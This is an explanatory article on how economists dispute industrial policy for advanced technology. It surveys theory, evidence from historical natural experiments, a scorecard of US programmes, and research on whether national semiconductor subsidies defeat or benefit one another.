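# How economists disagree about industrial policy for AI and advanced technology

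## What industrial policy is and what economists dispute about it

Industrial policy is government action that deliberately favours some economic activities over others to achieve a public goal. Examples include subsidising semiconductor factories, taxing imported steel to protect domestic mills, and paying for engineering degrees to build a software industry. The argument over it is about as old as economics. In a lecture on *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, the economist Réka Juhász traces the advocates back to Alexander Hamilton in 1790 and the sceptics to Adam Smith in 1776. In 1985 Gary Becker, later a Nobel laureate, declared that "the best industrial policy is none at all", but governments kept using it. In 2022 the United States passed the CHIPS Act, which funds semiconductor factories and research, and the argument now extends to data centres and AI developers.

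Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, define industrial policies as those that "explicitly target the transformation of the structure of economic activity" for some public goal. The goal is usually innovation or growth, but it can also be lower emissions, good jobs or the revival of a poor region. An industrial policy promotes some activities and not others, so a tax credit for chip factories fits the definition but a tax cut for every company does not. The policy can support services as well as manufacturing, and it can use tools other than subsidies, such as import protection, exemption from a regulation, or regular meetings where officials and firms work out what is holding an industry back. Most industrial policy comes with some conditionality, meaning requirements that a firm must meet to receive or keep public support. These can be loose, such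 as being small or located in a certain region, or demanding, such as hiring a set number of workers before receiving any money.

Critics use much the same definition. *Ten Lessons for Industrial Policy and One Chart* (Steven Davis, 2026) adds only that a government can also disfavour an industry. The World Bank report *Industrial Policy for Development* (Fernandes and Reed, 2026) defines industrial policy by its expected effect instead of the government's intent, and gives a different picture of which countries use it most. Juhász and colleagues report a count of policies from 2010 to 2022, sorted by purpose, in which the richest fifth of countries account for about three quarters of the total. Fernandes and Reed measure money instead, and find that business subsidies average 4.2 percent of GDP in upper-middle-income countries and 3.1 percent in rich ones. Both measures have flaws, since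 the count gives a grant to one firm the same weight as a national shipbuilding plan, and the Bank's total probably includes tax breaks that favour no particular industry.

### The case in principle

The case for industrial policy usually starts with market failure, where private decisions leave society worse off than it could be. Juhász and colleagues give three rationales for industrial policy: externalities, coordination failures, and public inputs that suit only some industries.

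An externality is a benefit or cost of an activity that falls on people other than those who carry it out. The standard example is learning. A firm that works out how to make a new product cheaply, or merely shows that the product sells, gives useful knowledge to every rival that follows but cannot charge them for it. Suppose the venture costs 100, earns the firm 90 and is worth 30 to others. The firm will not start, though society would gain 20 overall. National security can work the same way, since a manufacturer that buys rare earths from the cheapest foreign supplier does not count the risk to the country if supplies stop. Middle-class jobs may also keep a town stable and reduce crime, which employers do not count either. The remedy is a Pigovian subsidy, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, which pays the firm for the benefit it creates for others (30 in the example) and lets the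 firm decide whether to go ahead.

A coordination failure occurs when several investments would be profitable together, but nobody makes them because none is profitable alone. Juhász and colleagues describe two goods, each profitable only if someone also produces the other. The economy can end up with both or with neither, and no single firm can move it to the better outcome. Fernandes and Reed give industrial parks as the practical answer. Investors are reluctant to be first into a new industry, and a site with good infrastructure and its own rules, such as Morocco's Midparc zone for aeronautics in Casablanca, helps them arrive together. In principle, the government can solve the problem without a subsidy, either by getting the firms to commit at the same time or by guaranteeing each of them against loss. The guarantee costs nothing if the diagnosis is right, because the investments turn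 a profit, but taxpayers cover the losses if it is wrong.

Public inputs, such as transport and training, raise a different problem. The remedy is for the government to supply them itself, but it has to choose which ones to provide, whether or not it calls the result industrial policy. Money spent on a port can't be spent on roads, and a port beside a copper mine does little for a steel complex further up the coast. Training is just as specific. The Costa Rican Institute of Technology, for example, worked with Intel to design a degree in semiconductor manufacturing, which doesn't prepare students for unrelated fields such as nursing. Ricardo Hausmann and Rodrik described governments as "doomed to choose".

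In principle, then, only externalities call for a subsidy, but subsidies and export-related measures together make up almost 90 percent of all interventions in the count that Juhász and colleagues report.

### Information and capture

Opponents seldom contest this reasoning as theory, according to Juhász and colleagues. They doubt that real governments can act on it, partly because officials may know that markets fail without knowing where or by how much. In The American Spectator's *Et Tu, World Bank?*, Veronique de Rugy, a senior research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argues that this problem also affects gentler remedies, since someone must still decide where the industrial park goes and which skills deserve funding. She cites an example from Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in which governments in the 1990s were right to pick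 semiconductors and supercomputers but backed the wrong products and companies. The objection has force against industrial parks but less against ports and schools, because a government must decide where to put a port even if it doesn't choose an industry to support.

The other ground is political capture, the steering of public policy by the firms or groups that profit from it. A government may know where the market fails and still spend the money elsewhere because an industry lobbied for it. Externalities are a good pretext for such spending because they are easy to describe and very hard to measure. Fernandes and Reed quote a quip by the trade economist Jagdish Bhagwati, who called externalities "the first refuge of the scoundrels".

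Juhász and colleagues set out a small model that puts the rationale and the doubts on one line. Let θ, between 0 and 1, be the size of the market failure, A the productivity of the economy, s the rate of subsidy, and φ a measure of how badly the government intervenes. Economic performance g is then

g = (1 − θ(1 − s))A − φα(s)

where α(s) is the cost of the subsidy, which climbs ever more steeply as s rises. The best subsidy is the one at which a little more of it gains exactly what it costs, or θA = φα′(s). A bigger market failure argues for more subsidy, a less capable government for less. If the very first unit already costs more than it gains, the best subsidy is zero and Becker was right. In these terms the information objection is that officials do not know θ. The capture objection is that they are not trying to solve the equation.

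Some economists make a more technical criticism. They accept that the market failures exist but question how much fixing them is worth. Juhász and colleagues discuss a trade model by Bartelme and co-authors in which production subsidies bring only modest gains because demand responds weakly to price, so the structure of the economy hardly shifts. Fernandes and Reed cite an estimate of 0.59 to 2.06 percent of GDP for the gain from dealing with spillovers (knowledge or cost savings that pass from one firm or country to another) across industries. The top of that range is less than a third of what East Asia's fastest-growing economies added in a single year.

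### Whether governments can drop losers

Juhász and colleagues answer the practical objections by holding governments to a lower standard. They argue that a government backing uncertain ventures should expect some to fail, as any investor does, and that having no failures would suggest officials had been too timid. The government does need to be able to withdraw support from failing ventures. Their example is a pair of loan guarantees from the US Department of Energy. Solyndra, a solar cell maker, failed, while Tesla, which had a similar guarantee, avoided failure and became a very large company. They add that four projects of the Fundación Chile, most importantly salmon farming, reportedly paid for everything else it tried.

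Two American loans are little evidence for or against industrial policy, and the article notes that both sides rely on favourite examples. The Solyndra case also shows how hard it can be for a government to withdraw support, since the company kept receiving it long after its prospects had clearly gone. The article recommends clear benchmarks, close monitoring and an explicit procedure for reversing course.

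Davis, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, doubts that such safeguards would hold. In April 2026 he argued to a Hoover panel on industrial policy for national security that an industrial policy creates groups that gain from it and organise to keep it. In a democracy, the policy therefore becomes entrenched, whether it has worked, failed or outlived its purpose. Losing money makes a private firm stop a failing project, but no similar pressure stops a public programme. If this is right, a government starts to lose its ability to drop losers as soon as it adopts the policy. In his view, politics also distorts even careful designs before they are enacted, so benchmarks would not help much.

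Davis's slides present all this as observation and don't count how many programmes outlive their use. He also grants exceptions: the Manhattan Project, the moon landing, and Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines. Each had a goal that anyone could check, and he thinks it helps if a policy expires naturally. But Fernandes and Reed, economists at the World Bank, warn that automatic end dates can cut support off before learning-by-doing, the fall in unit cost that comes with production experience, has had time to happen. The World Bank would make extensions depend on demonstrated improvement. Davis would presumably reply that firms will always find some improvement to show if it lets them keep a subsidy.

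Juhász and colleagues also argue more broadly that poor information and powerful insiders affect education, health and infrastructure too, yet economists in those areas debate how the government should act, and hardly ever whether it should. The comparison seems fair on information but less convincing on capture by insiders. A subsidy for a handful of chipmakers has a few large beneficiaries with strong reasons to organise, while a school system has many pupils, each with few resources for lobbying.

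### Who the participants are

Juhász works at the University of British Columbia, Nathan Lane at Oxford and Dani Rodrik at Harvard's Kennedy School. In their article, first released as a working paper in August 2023, they argue that economists have wasted effort on whether governments should pursue industrial policy and should study how to do it instead. They also argue that recent research is more favourable to industrial policy than older work. They do not endorse it wholesale, and they caution against generalising broadly from East Asia's success.

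Much of the case against industrial policy comes from the Peterson Institute for International Economics in Washington, though its economists are less hostile to it than that suggests. Gary Hufbauer, a trade specialist at the institute, graded 18 American episodes with Jung in *Scoring 50 years of US industrial policy, 1970-2020*. They rate support for research highly and import protection poorly. Chad Bown, a former chief economist of the US State Department, studies trade and chips. In *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*, Bown and Wang (2024) accept that learning-by-doing in chip manufacturing can spill over to the rest of the economy, giving governments a possible role.

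In *America's Zero-Sum Economics Doesn't Add Up* (2023), Adam Posen, the institute's president, accepts that subsidies can be useful but warns against shutting the country off from the world. In the passage that the blog Marginal Revolution (2023) reprinted, he accuses Washington of trying to take production away from other countries. Axios placed him among economists broadly sympathetic to the Biden administration's goals in *The case against Biden and Trump efforts to boost U.S. industry* (2023).

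Critics outside Peterson include Davis, de Rugy and Lincicome. In *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism*, Lincicome (2026) criticises the US government's ownership stakes in private companies. An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations calls the market fundamentalist a straw man, since most sceptics accept that industrial policy can succeed but expect many failures. Davis, for example, lists areas where the United States could in principle benefit from it, including munitions, shipbuilding and supply-chain chokepoints.

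### Professional opinion in 2026

The clearest sign of a shift came from the World Bank, which lends to developing countries and advises them. In 1993 its study of the East Asian miracle concluded that promoting specific industries had generally not worked and held little promise elsewhere. Arun reports in *World Bank's Recantation of a Dogma* that the Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, admitted on 17 March 2026 that this dismissal had been a mistake. In his foreword to the report by Fernandes and Reed, Gill writes that the old advice has "the practical value of a floppy disk". The reasons given have more to do with changed conditions than with new theory. Governments can draw on better-educated people, inflation is lower, and economies trade more, which makes it easier to see whether a favoured firm can compete abroad.

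The new advice is heavily qualified. It covers 15 tools and matches them to the size of a country's market, the capacity of its officials to deal with many firms, and the room in its budget. A country short of all three can feasibly use industrial parks, bans on exporting raw commodities, and a deliberately undervalued currency, while China or the United States could use all 15 tools. The report advises every government to keep improving institutions and basics such as health and education, prefer public inputs such as training, and treat most subsidies and tariffs as a last resort. In the foreword, Gill puts the average gain at just 1 percent of GDP, even under ideal conditions, and complains that developing countries carry out industrial policy badly far too often. The report acknowledges that the Bank's own staff remain sceptical.

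The report also addresses a somewhat different problem from the American one. Fernandes and Reed include a survey of 32 Bank economists on why their client governments wanted industrial policy. Three quarters named economic development in general, and 3 percent named national security, which is a much stronger motive in rich countries.

Some supporters of industrial policy criticized the World Bank's shift. ITIF's *World Bank, Where's Your Industrial Policy Mea Culpa?* (2026), from a Washington think tank that has long argued for such policies, called the Bank's advice "a wolf in sheep's clothing" that tells governments first of all to abstain. That overstates the Bank's position, because the passage tells governments to keep strengthening their institutions and then recommends industrial parks and training. Mariana Mazzucato and Lara Merling of University College London, in Social Europe's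 *A New Economics for the 21st Century* (2026), welcomed the shift but objected that the Bank still sees the state as a repairer of market failures, when the state should be shaping markets around public missions. Their objection would also apply to much of the case that Juhász, Lane and Rodrik make.

From the other side, de Rugy argued that the Bank had learned nothing new about state-led industry and had simply followed its most powerful shareholders, the United States and Western Europe, once they adopted it themselves. The timing fits her account, though a political motive would not make the advice wrong. Venugopalan wrote on a Harvard Kennedy School blog that the report and a new paper on conditionality by Rodrik and Mazzucato together form the most substantive framework yet for designing such policies. These responses are not a representative sample of economists, but they suggest that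 development specialists have largely moved on to how governments should carry out industrial policy, while free-market economists in the United States still dispute whether governments should use it at all.

Noah Smith, an economics writer who describes himself as an enthusiast for industrial policy, thinks the term itself is now unhelpful. In Asia Times, he points out that it covers tariffs, export promotion, subsidies and efforts to attract foreign investors, which work differently and have different records. He also considers special treatment for AI to be classic industrial policy. In his view, a government picks a winner when it rewrites its rules so that companies can build more data centres, or when it uses export controls (legal limits on selling specified technology to specified foreign buyers) to hold back a competitor. He does not see many free-market economists disagreeing with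 that choice.

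## How each side tests whether past policies worked

Economists used to test industrial policy by asking whether the industries that got the most help also performed best. Studies from the 1980s to the early 2000s found that industries with more subsidy or protection tended to have lower productivity, even in Japan and South Korea, and many economists concluded that the help was useless or harmful. Critics still cite this work. *The Curse of Nostalgia* (Manak, 2024) draws on research that found no evidence that industrial policy had raised productivity growth in Japan's fast-growing or advanced sectors.

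Juhász and colleagues argue that this pattern proves very little, because it could also appear if a government chose its subsidies perfectly. Similarly, people who take a lot of medicine are sicker on average than people who take none, but this doesn't show that medicine makes people ill.

### Why the old correlation proves little

Their small model, applied to one industry at a time, makes the point exactly:

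g = (1 − θ(1 − s))A − φα(s)

As before, g is performance, A is productivity, θ is the market failure, s is the subsidy and α(s) is its cost, where φ is higher for a less capable government. With no subsidy, performance is (1 − θ)A, so a bigger market failure means a weaker industry. A subsidy closes part of the gap between performance and A, but its cost rises as it grows, so even an ideal government stops before closing the whole gap.

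If A = 1, φ = 1 and α(s) = s²/2, the best subsidy equals θ, the size of the market failure. A well-meaning government that faces market failures of 0.2 in one industry and 0.6 in another therefore sets subsidies of 0.2 and 0.6. In a second case, the market failure is 0.2 in both industries, but one gets a subsidy of 0.6 because it has friends in the ministry.

| Government | Market failure θ | Subsidy s | Performance g | Performance with no subsidy |
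|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Well-meaning | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Swayed by politics | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Swayed by politics | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Under both governments, the industry with the larger subsidy performs worse. That subsidy raises the industry's performance from 0.40 to 0.58 under the well-meaning government and lowers it from 0.80 to 0.74 under the political one. The two cases look alike to a researcher, who sees the subsidies and the performance but not the market failures or the motives. The gap between the industries is wider under the well-meaning government (0.24 against 0.08), so even a strong negative correlation between subsidies and performance is not evidence of bad policy.

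Juhász and colleagues write the government's aim as λg + π(s), where λ is the weight on economic performance and π(s) is the political benefit of the subsidy. The dispute over capture is largely about λ, which the correlation between subsidies and performance does not reveal. Only one simple account predicts the opposite pattern, in which better-supported industries also do better. It assumes that industries differ only in how capably the government can support them. For example, with θ at 0.6, doubling φ from 1 to 2 lowers the best subsidy from 0.6 to 0.3 and performance from 0.58 to 0.49. The old findings count against this account, but few people would claim that capability is the only difference.

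This removes an argument against the policies but is not evidence that they worked. Japan's government spent heavily on declining industries as well as new ones, which would lower the correlation. Juhász and colleagues see this as a reason to distrust the correlation, while Manak considers propping up declining industries one of the drawbacks of industrial policy.

### Blockades and shipyards

Newer studies rely on natural experiments, historical events that exposed some places or industries to a change and not others, for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Juhász (2018), *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, uses the Napoleonic Wars. The blockade against Britain shielded some regions of the French Empire from British cotton yarn much more than others, and it was not designed to help French spinners. The better-shielded regions built more mechanised spinning capacity and still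 had more long after the blockade ended. They also had higher industrial value added per person into the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later. An earlier version, Juhász (2015), also reported higher labour productivity in their spinning firms.

This is good evidence for the infant-industry argument, which holds that a new industry may need temporary shelter while it learns, but it doesn't show whether a policy worked, because there wasn't one. Juhász has warned against using it to justify protection now. She told the American Economic Association that such arguments really work only for countries behind the technology frontier, and that American steelmakers have already had a chance to learn.

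Follow-up work on the same mills found that many early ones ran the new machines very inefficiently because they got things like the factory layout wrong. Later mills copied what worked. Juhász and colleagues conclude that a subsidy to a firm that does badly may still have paid for knowledge the whole industry used, which is an example of the learning externality. But people could use the same argument to excuse almost any failed subsidy unless they had to show that other firms learned from the subsidized one.

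The results for ships are more mixed. Hanlon (2020), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Input Cost Advantages in Shipbuilding*, follows the industry from 1850 to 1911. North America led in wooden ships, but metal was cheaper in Britain, so metal shipbuilding developed there. Britain's cost advantage had largely disappeared after 1890, but it stayed dominant, which Hanlon attributes to its pools of skilled workers. North American builders who faced British competition struggled to switch to metal, while those sheltered from it, such as builders on the Great Lakes, switched more easily. Protection seems to have helped the sheltered yards adopt the new technology, but Juhász and colleagues note little sign that they ever became competitive abroad.

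Other studies use more recent historical accidents. After the Second World War, Finland had to pay the Soviet Union reparations in ships, locomotives, cables and engines, which forced it into complex industries where it had little experience. Juhász and colleagues report that Matti Mitrunen's study found that the places that did this work later expanded into related industries, and that children who grew up there got more education and were more upwardly mobile. In Britain, EU rules determined which depressed areas could receive investment subsidies. The subsidies raised employment but not productivity, and only small firms responded. A similar Italian scheme raised employment by 17 percent over six years.

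Juhász and colleagues acknowledge a problem with all such work. A study that isolates subsidies allocated by chance measures the effect of handing out subsidies at random. Opponents can fairly respond to a good result by saying that real governments give money to whoever lobbies hardest, and supporters can fairly respond to a bad one by saying that nobody ever proposed handing out subsidies at random.

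### South Korea's heavy industry drive

In *Manufacturing Revolutions*, Lane (2025) avoids part of this problem by studying a policy that a government chose deliberately but started and ended because of outside events. In 1969 President Nixon declared that the United States would stop giving its Asian allies direct military support. South Korea had no arms industry and faced a hostile, better-armed North. In January 1973 President Park Chung-hee's government launched a drive to build up six sectors: steel, nonferrous metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. The drive ended when an assassin killed Park in 1979 and his successors dismantled the incentives.

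The main tool was cheap credit. Policy loans had interest rates averaging 5 percentage points below those on ordinary loans, and longer terms. Firms in the six sectors also got tax breaks and could import what they needed with little or no duty, but protection of their home market doesn't seem to have risen much.

Lane compares the targeted industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing for each year from 1967 to 1986. Relative to 1972, the baseline year, output grew over 100 percent more in the targeted industries than in the others, and labour productivity was more than 15 percent higher. The targeted industries were also 10 percentage points more likely to gain a comparative advantage in world markets. Industries that bought from the targeted industries also expanded, while those that supplied them gained little. The gains outlasted the policy, and some appeared only after it had ended,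 so an evaluation in 1979 would have missed those.

The comparison assumes that both groups of industries would have kept to their earlier paths without the drive. But Korean planners borrowed heavily from Japan's plans and chose six sectors they thought were within reach, so some might have grown quickly anyway. Lane's best answer is that foreign lenders, with money at stake, did not think so. The World Bank refused to back a steel mill in 1969 because it saw no comparative advantage in Korean steel. Lane also compares Korean industries with the same industries abroad, and he finds no sign that the drive crowded out investment in other Korean industries.

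The study provides strong evidence that industrial policy can change what a country is good at. It doesn't settle whether Korea was better off overall, which depends on how else the money could have been used. Juhász and colleagues cite work on Korean plants suggesting that the drive misallocated resources, but they also cite a 2025 study by Choi and Levchenko whose model implies considerable long-run welfare gains.

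It is also unclear whether the result applies to other countries. Lane argues that the threat of invasion kept lobbying out of the choice of sectors. This makes the episode a cleaner experiment but poor evidence about countries where lobbying is routine. Juhász and colleagues, including Lane, call Korea's drive "almost certainly exceptionally effective". They cite a cross-country study of steel policies in which steel-using industries in developing countries exported less, unlike in Korea.

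China's shipbuilding programme succeeded just as plainly if judged by the number of ships built, but not if judged by the return on public money. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025) use data on individual firms from 1998 to 2014 and a model of how firms enter, invest, produce and close. They find that the policy dramatically raised investment and China's share of the world market, but also led to low returns, a fragmented industry and idle capacity. According to Juhász and colleagues' account of an earlier version of the paper, subsidies for production and investment worked fairly well, while subsidies for new firms to enter wasted money.

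Korea and China also provide evidence on whether governments know enough to choose which sectors to support. Ernest Liu, whose work Juhász and colleagues discuss, calculated which sectors a planner should support when market imperfections build up along supply chains. The answer depends on which sectors buy from which, and statistical offices already record this. Both countries' policies favoured sectors that score high on his measure. That weakens the claim that officials can't know where to intervene, at least in economies with supply chains as simply structured as theirs.

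### Wartime research and the Moon

The United States has also tried picking technologies to support. In 1941 it created the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which funded and coordinated civilian scientists' work on military problems such as radar. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat compared places that received more of this money with places that received less. The places that received more already produced more patents before the war, but their lead was not growing, so Gross and Sampat could compare how each group changed afterwards.

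The main example in the American Economic Association's *The roots of US innovation clusters* (2024) is Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of the MIT laboratory that developed radar. Annual patenting there roughly doubled during World War II and fell back when the war ended. It then began to climb again, while patenting in the state's other counties stayed fairly flat. Juhász and colleagues add that the research money's whole long-run effect nationwide came from the 5 percent of clusters that had been most innovative in 1930. The money seems to have strengthened places that were already strong, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to build a new Silicon Valley in a struggling region.

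The Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon in 1969, was larger still. NASA's funding peaked at over 0.7 percent of GDP. Its effects are hard to measure because NASA gave contracts to firms that were already good at this kind of work and might have grown anyway. To get around this, Kantor and Whalley (2023), in *Moonshot*, used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to identify what spaceflight required, then searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies. This showed which industries in which counties had the right skills before the space race began, without relying on NASA's choices. They then followed those industries from 1947 to 1992.

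The contractors' employment, output and capital grew by 35 to 50 percent, as Kantor explains in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025). But the gains did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties, and the contractors did not become much more productive.

The estimated effect of NASA spending on local manufacturing output fell sharply between the 2023 draft and the published paper. In the draft, each dollar of spending raised output by about $1.60, roughly what other government spending achieved in comparable studies. The published figure is about $0.30, against $0.60 to $0.80 for government spending in general, according to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor teaches. The draft's abstract described the economic effects as "meaningful", while Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, call them "only modest". Juhász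 and colleagues relied on the draft when they listed Apollo among programmes with fairly large local effects, so that part of their case is now weaker.

The estimate probably misses some benefits. According to the 2023 draft, it excludes NASA's spending at universities and its own research centres, as well as any gains outside manufacturing or abroad. Kantor attributes the weak spillovers to Apollo being applied engineering, which sped up existing ideas but produced little new knowledge. This can't be the whole explanation, since wartime radar research was also applied and Sampat takes it as proof that such work can have lasting effects. The findings may differ partly because Gross and Sampat counted patents, while Kantor and Whalley measured factory output and productivity. Whalley advises judging a mission mainly by how much the country values completing it.

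### Scoring 18 American episodes

Hufbauer and Jung took a more direct approach and gave each of their 18 episodes letter grades. Some episodes involved trade measures to close the American market or open foreign ones, some involved federal or state subsidies to particular firms, and some involved research funding. According to Timothy Taylor's blog, Conversable Economist, they asked whether the industry became competitive, usually in world markets; whether the policy saved jobs at a reasonable cost, meaning no more per job than that job's wage; and whether it advanced the technological frontier. The grades ran from A to D, and they converted them to numbers (4 for an A, 1 for a D, and 4.5 for the rare A+) to compare episodes.

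Hufbauer and Jung gave steel protection three Ds, for competitiveness, jobs and technology. The industry exported about 8 percent of its output in 2019, the same as in 1970, and still wanted protection as much as ever. President Trump's 25 percent tariffs cost steel users about $900,000 a year for each job saved, about 15 times the average steelworker's wage of $59,000. The main technical advance of the period was the minimill, which makes steel from scrap, and Hufbauer and Jung do not credit protection for it. Nucor, the leading minimill company, argued for free trade for much of the period.

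Hufbauer and Jung find that industrial policy can save or create jobs, but often at a high price. In about half the episodes they studied, each job cost less than the going wage, though the calculation leaves out jobs probably lost in industries that buy the protected product. In an interview, *Making US Industrial Policy Effective*, they add that states that lure car or electronics factories with tax breaks mostly move jobs around the country.

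They also conclude that import protection rarely works. They make an exception for a trade barrier, or the threat of one, that persuades a world-class foreign firm to build in the United States, as Toyota did in the 1980s. Otherwise, they prefer trade policy that opens markets abroad.

They conclude that backing a single firm to advance a technology produces inconsistent results, because it shuts out approaches that other scientists or companies might have tried. They prefer to support several rivals at once, as Operation Warp Speed did.

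Research funding has by far the best record among past industrial policies, and the best performer is DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. Its experts receive broad guidance and award grants to promising but risky projects without political interference. Private firms then turn the successes into products. The government created both DARPA and NASA in 1958 in response to a Soviet satellite, but NASA's contractors worked towards one engineering goal.

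### What the two methods can and can't show

The scorecard's weakness is that it doesn't estimate what would have happened without the policy. Steel exports stood at 8 percent of output in both 1970 and 2019. Protection achieved something if they would otherwise have fallen to 4 percent, and did real damage if they would have risen to 12 percent, but it gets a D in both cases. The questions also somewhat favour research programmes over tariffs. One is whether the policy advanced the technological frontier, which is the purpose of a research programme but not of a tariff meant to save jobs in old mills. The cost per job is harder to dismiss, because it compares the price of the policy with what the government could have paid the workers directly.

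Natural experiments handle the counterfactual much better but reveal less about how governments run industrial policy in practice. Juhász and colleagues concede that most natural experiments on particular industries are "too abstract to inform policy making in any realistic way", with Korea as the one exception. They also note that researchers tend to study settings where the historical record already suggests industrial policy could work. That makes the results a poor guide to the average policy. Two of the leading studies are by Juhász and Lane themselves, so in their review they are partly assessing their own work. Hufbauer and Jung's grades are rough, but they cover policies as Congress, presidents and states actually ran them, including the lobbying.

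The two methods are mostly used to answer different questions, and their results conflict less than the rhetoric around them. Protection helped French spinners, who were behind Britain and had a technology to learn. It did little for American steelmakers, who were not in that position, as one would expect from Juhász's own warning. Both sides also favor competition. Juhász and colleagues cite a study of Chinese firms in which subsidies and tax holidays raised productivity when they went to more competitive industries, while tariffs and loans did not. This is consistent with Hufbauer and Jung's preference for backing several rivals.

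The two sides come closest to agreeing on public research. Hufbauer and Jung want more support for top universities and more generous tax credits for research by leading companies, including foreign ones. Juhász and colleagues describe a fairly wide consensus among economists in favour of policies that encourage innovation in general, and think larger programmes aimed at particular technologies may also have a place. The evidence for those larger programmes is thinner, especially since the Apollo estimates were revised down. They can also work against other aims of industrial policy. Sampat warns that big research efforts tied to particular places may widen regional gaps even when they succeed.

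## Whether national subsidies defeat one another: the case of semiconductors

Studies of Korea's heavy industry drive or the Apollo programme examine what a policy did for the country that paid for it. But other countries can respond by subsidising the same industry, which may lead to a subsidy race in which governments keep raising their support to attract or retain the same factories. Hufbauer and Jung found that when US states bid for factories, they mostly move jobs around the country. Semiconductors are a good test of whether the same happens between countries, because nearly every major producing country subsidises them.

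### Posen's objection

Posen accepts some subsidies but objects to using them to take production from other countries while shutting out foreign companies, even those from allied countries. In his 2023 essay, quoted by Marginal Revolution, he argues that this approach rests on four mistaken beliefs: that it is smart for a country to rig the rules in its own favour, that it can be self-sufficient, that more subsidies are better, and that what matters is where goods are made.

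In a Marketplace interview, *"Made in America" policy can actually hurt the U.S., economist says*, Posen said that when the United States favours its own producers, other rich and middle-income countries want to subsidise theirs too. The world economy then splits into separate markets with different standards, which reduces competition and slows innovation. Posen would rather spend the money on universities, research and training. He also thinks countries benefit from a technology mainly by using it. In his account, the United States pulled ahead in the 1990s because its businesses adopted information technology widely, while Europe and China held themselves back by protecting national champions.

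Katherine Tai, President Biden's trade representative, argued the other side in the same issue of Foreign Policy. According to Axios, she said the aim was to lift up American workers and infrastructure, not to contain China. This doesn't really answer Posen, since other governments may respond to a subsidy whatever its motive.

By October 2025 his main target of criticism had changed. Posen (2025), in *A Changing Economic Geography*, compares President Trump's tariffs, and his demands that Japan and South Korea invest hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States, to a protection racket. He describes Biden's policies more mildly, as selective interventions that he "didn't entirely support". He was discussing trade and alliances rather than chip subsidies, so he seems to have shifted his emphasis more than his views.

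### An invented subsidy race

A simple example with invented numbers shows when a subsidy race is wasteful. Countries A and B each host one chip plant. The table shows what each country ends up with after paying for any subsidy, with A's figure first. In the second row, each country's subsidy also brings the other a spillover worth 4, perhaps because engineers in one country learn from the other's plant.

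| | Neither subsidises | Only A subsidises | Both subsidise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spillover | 10, 10 | 14, 0 | 7, 7 |
| Spillover worth 4 | 10, 10 | 14, 4 | 11, 11 |

Without a spillover, each country does better by subsidising, no matter what the other does. It gets 14 instead of 10 if the other holds back, and 7 instead of 0 if the other subsidises. So both subsidise and get 7 each, though they could have had 10 each by agreeing not to. This is the outcome Posen fears. With the spillover, both still subsidise, but they get 11 each, which is more than the 10 they would get if both held back. The same is true of any spillover worth more than 3.

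The spillover doesn't change either country's incentive to subsidise. In both rows, A gains 4 by subsidising if B doesn't subsidise and 7 if B does. Governments therefore behave the same way whether the race is wasteful or useful, so the fact that they are all subsidising chips doesn't show which it is. The answer depends on how large the spillovers are.

### What chipmakers learn from each other

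The most likely spillover in chips comes from learning-by-doing. As Bown and Wang report, Irwin and Klenow studied memory chips from 1974 to 1992 and found that unit costs fell 20 percent each time cumulative output doubled. If the first batch costs 100 per chip, the cost falls to 80 after one doubling and 64 after two. Each doubling takes as much production as everything before it, so early experience cuts costs fastest.

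A company that expects to learn from its own production already has a reason to sell cheaply at first and make its money later, so its learning alone doesn't justify a subsidy. A subsidy makes more sense if other companies learn from it too, but some of them may be abroad.

Goldberg, Juhász, Lane and colleagues (2026) try to measure this in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*. They use 17,089 responses to a quarterly industry survey from 2004 to 2019, in which companies that design chips reported what they paid foundries (factories that make chips for other firms). The survey covers about a fifth of the wafers made for such companies worldwide, and the study leaves out memory chips. The survey gives each foundry's country but not its name, so they model each country as a single producer, which is reasonable for Taiwan, where the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company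 (TSMC) dominates.

They first estimate how buyers respond to prices, then use this to work out the production cost behind each price. Finally, they test how cost changes with experience, after allowing for wages, chip quality and other differences. They define a foundry's experience with one type of chip as

H = 1 + Y + αX + μW

where Y is its own past output of that type, X is its past output of other types, and W is other countries' past output of the same type. Cost varies in proportion to H raised to the power γ. They estimate γ at −0.36, so doubling H multiplies cost by about 0.78, a fall of 22 percent.

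This figure depends heavily on what counts as experience. If foundries learn only from making the same type of chip themselves, the estimate is 4.5 percent. It rises to 12 percent with learning from other types, and to 22 percent with learning from other countries. The estimate for μ is 0.14, which means a foundry learns about a seventh as much from a wafer made abroad as from one it makes itself. But the rest of the world often makes more than seven times as many wafers as the foundry does, so foreign experience may matter more in total.

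The evidence for this learning comes mainly from the prices of latecomers. Chinese foundries, for example, started selling 90-nanometre chips at lower prices than the early leaders, Taiwan and Japan, and then cut those prices more slowly, as one would expect if they had learned from the leaders before they started. A temporary subsidy for new Chinese production would produce much the same price pattern. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, though they find similar prices in other countries that entered late. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.058 that puts the plausible range for μ at roughly 0.02 to 0.25, so the spillover could be substantial or quite small.

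It could also shrink if companies stop sharing knowledge, which probably travels through shared customers, equipment makers, licences and engineers who change jobs, or if governments restrict it. The United States has done so with export controls introduced after the period the survey covers. The team is using its estimates to simulate a subsidy race between two countries, but the February 2026 version doesn't include the results. For now, the study gives a reason to think a chip race could benefit both sides, but it doesn't show that it does.

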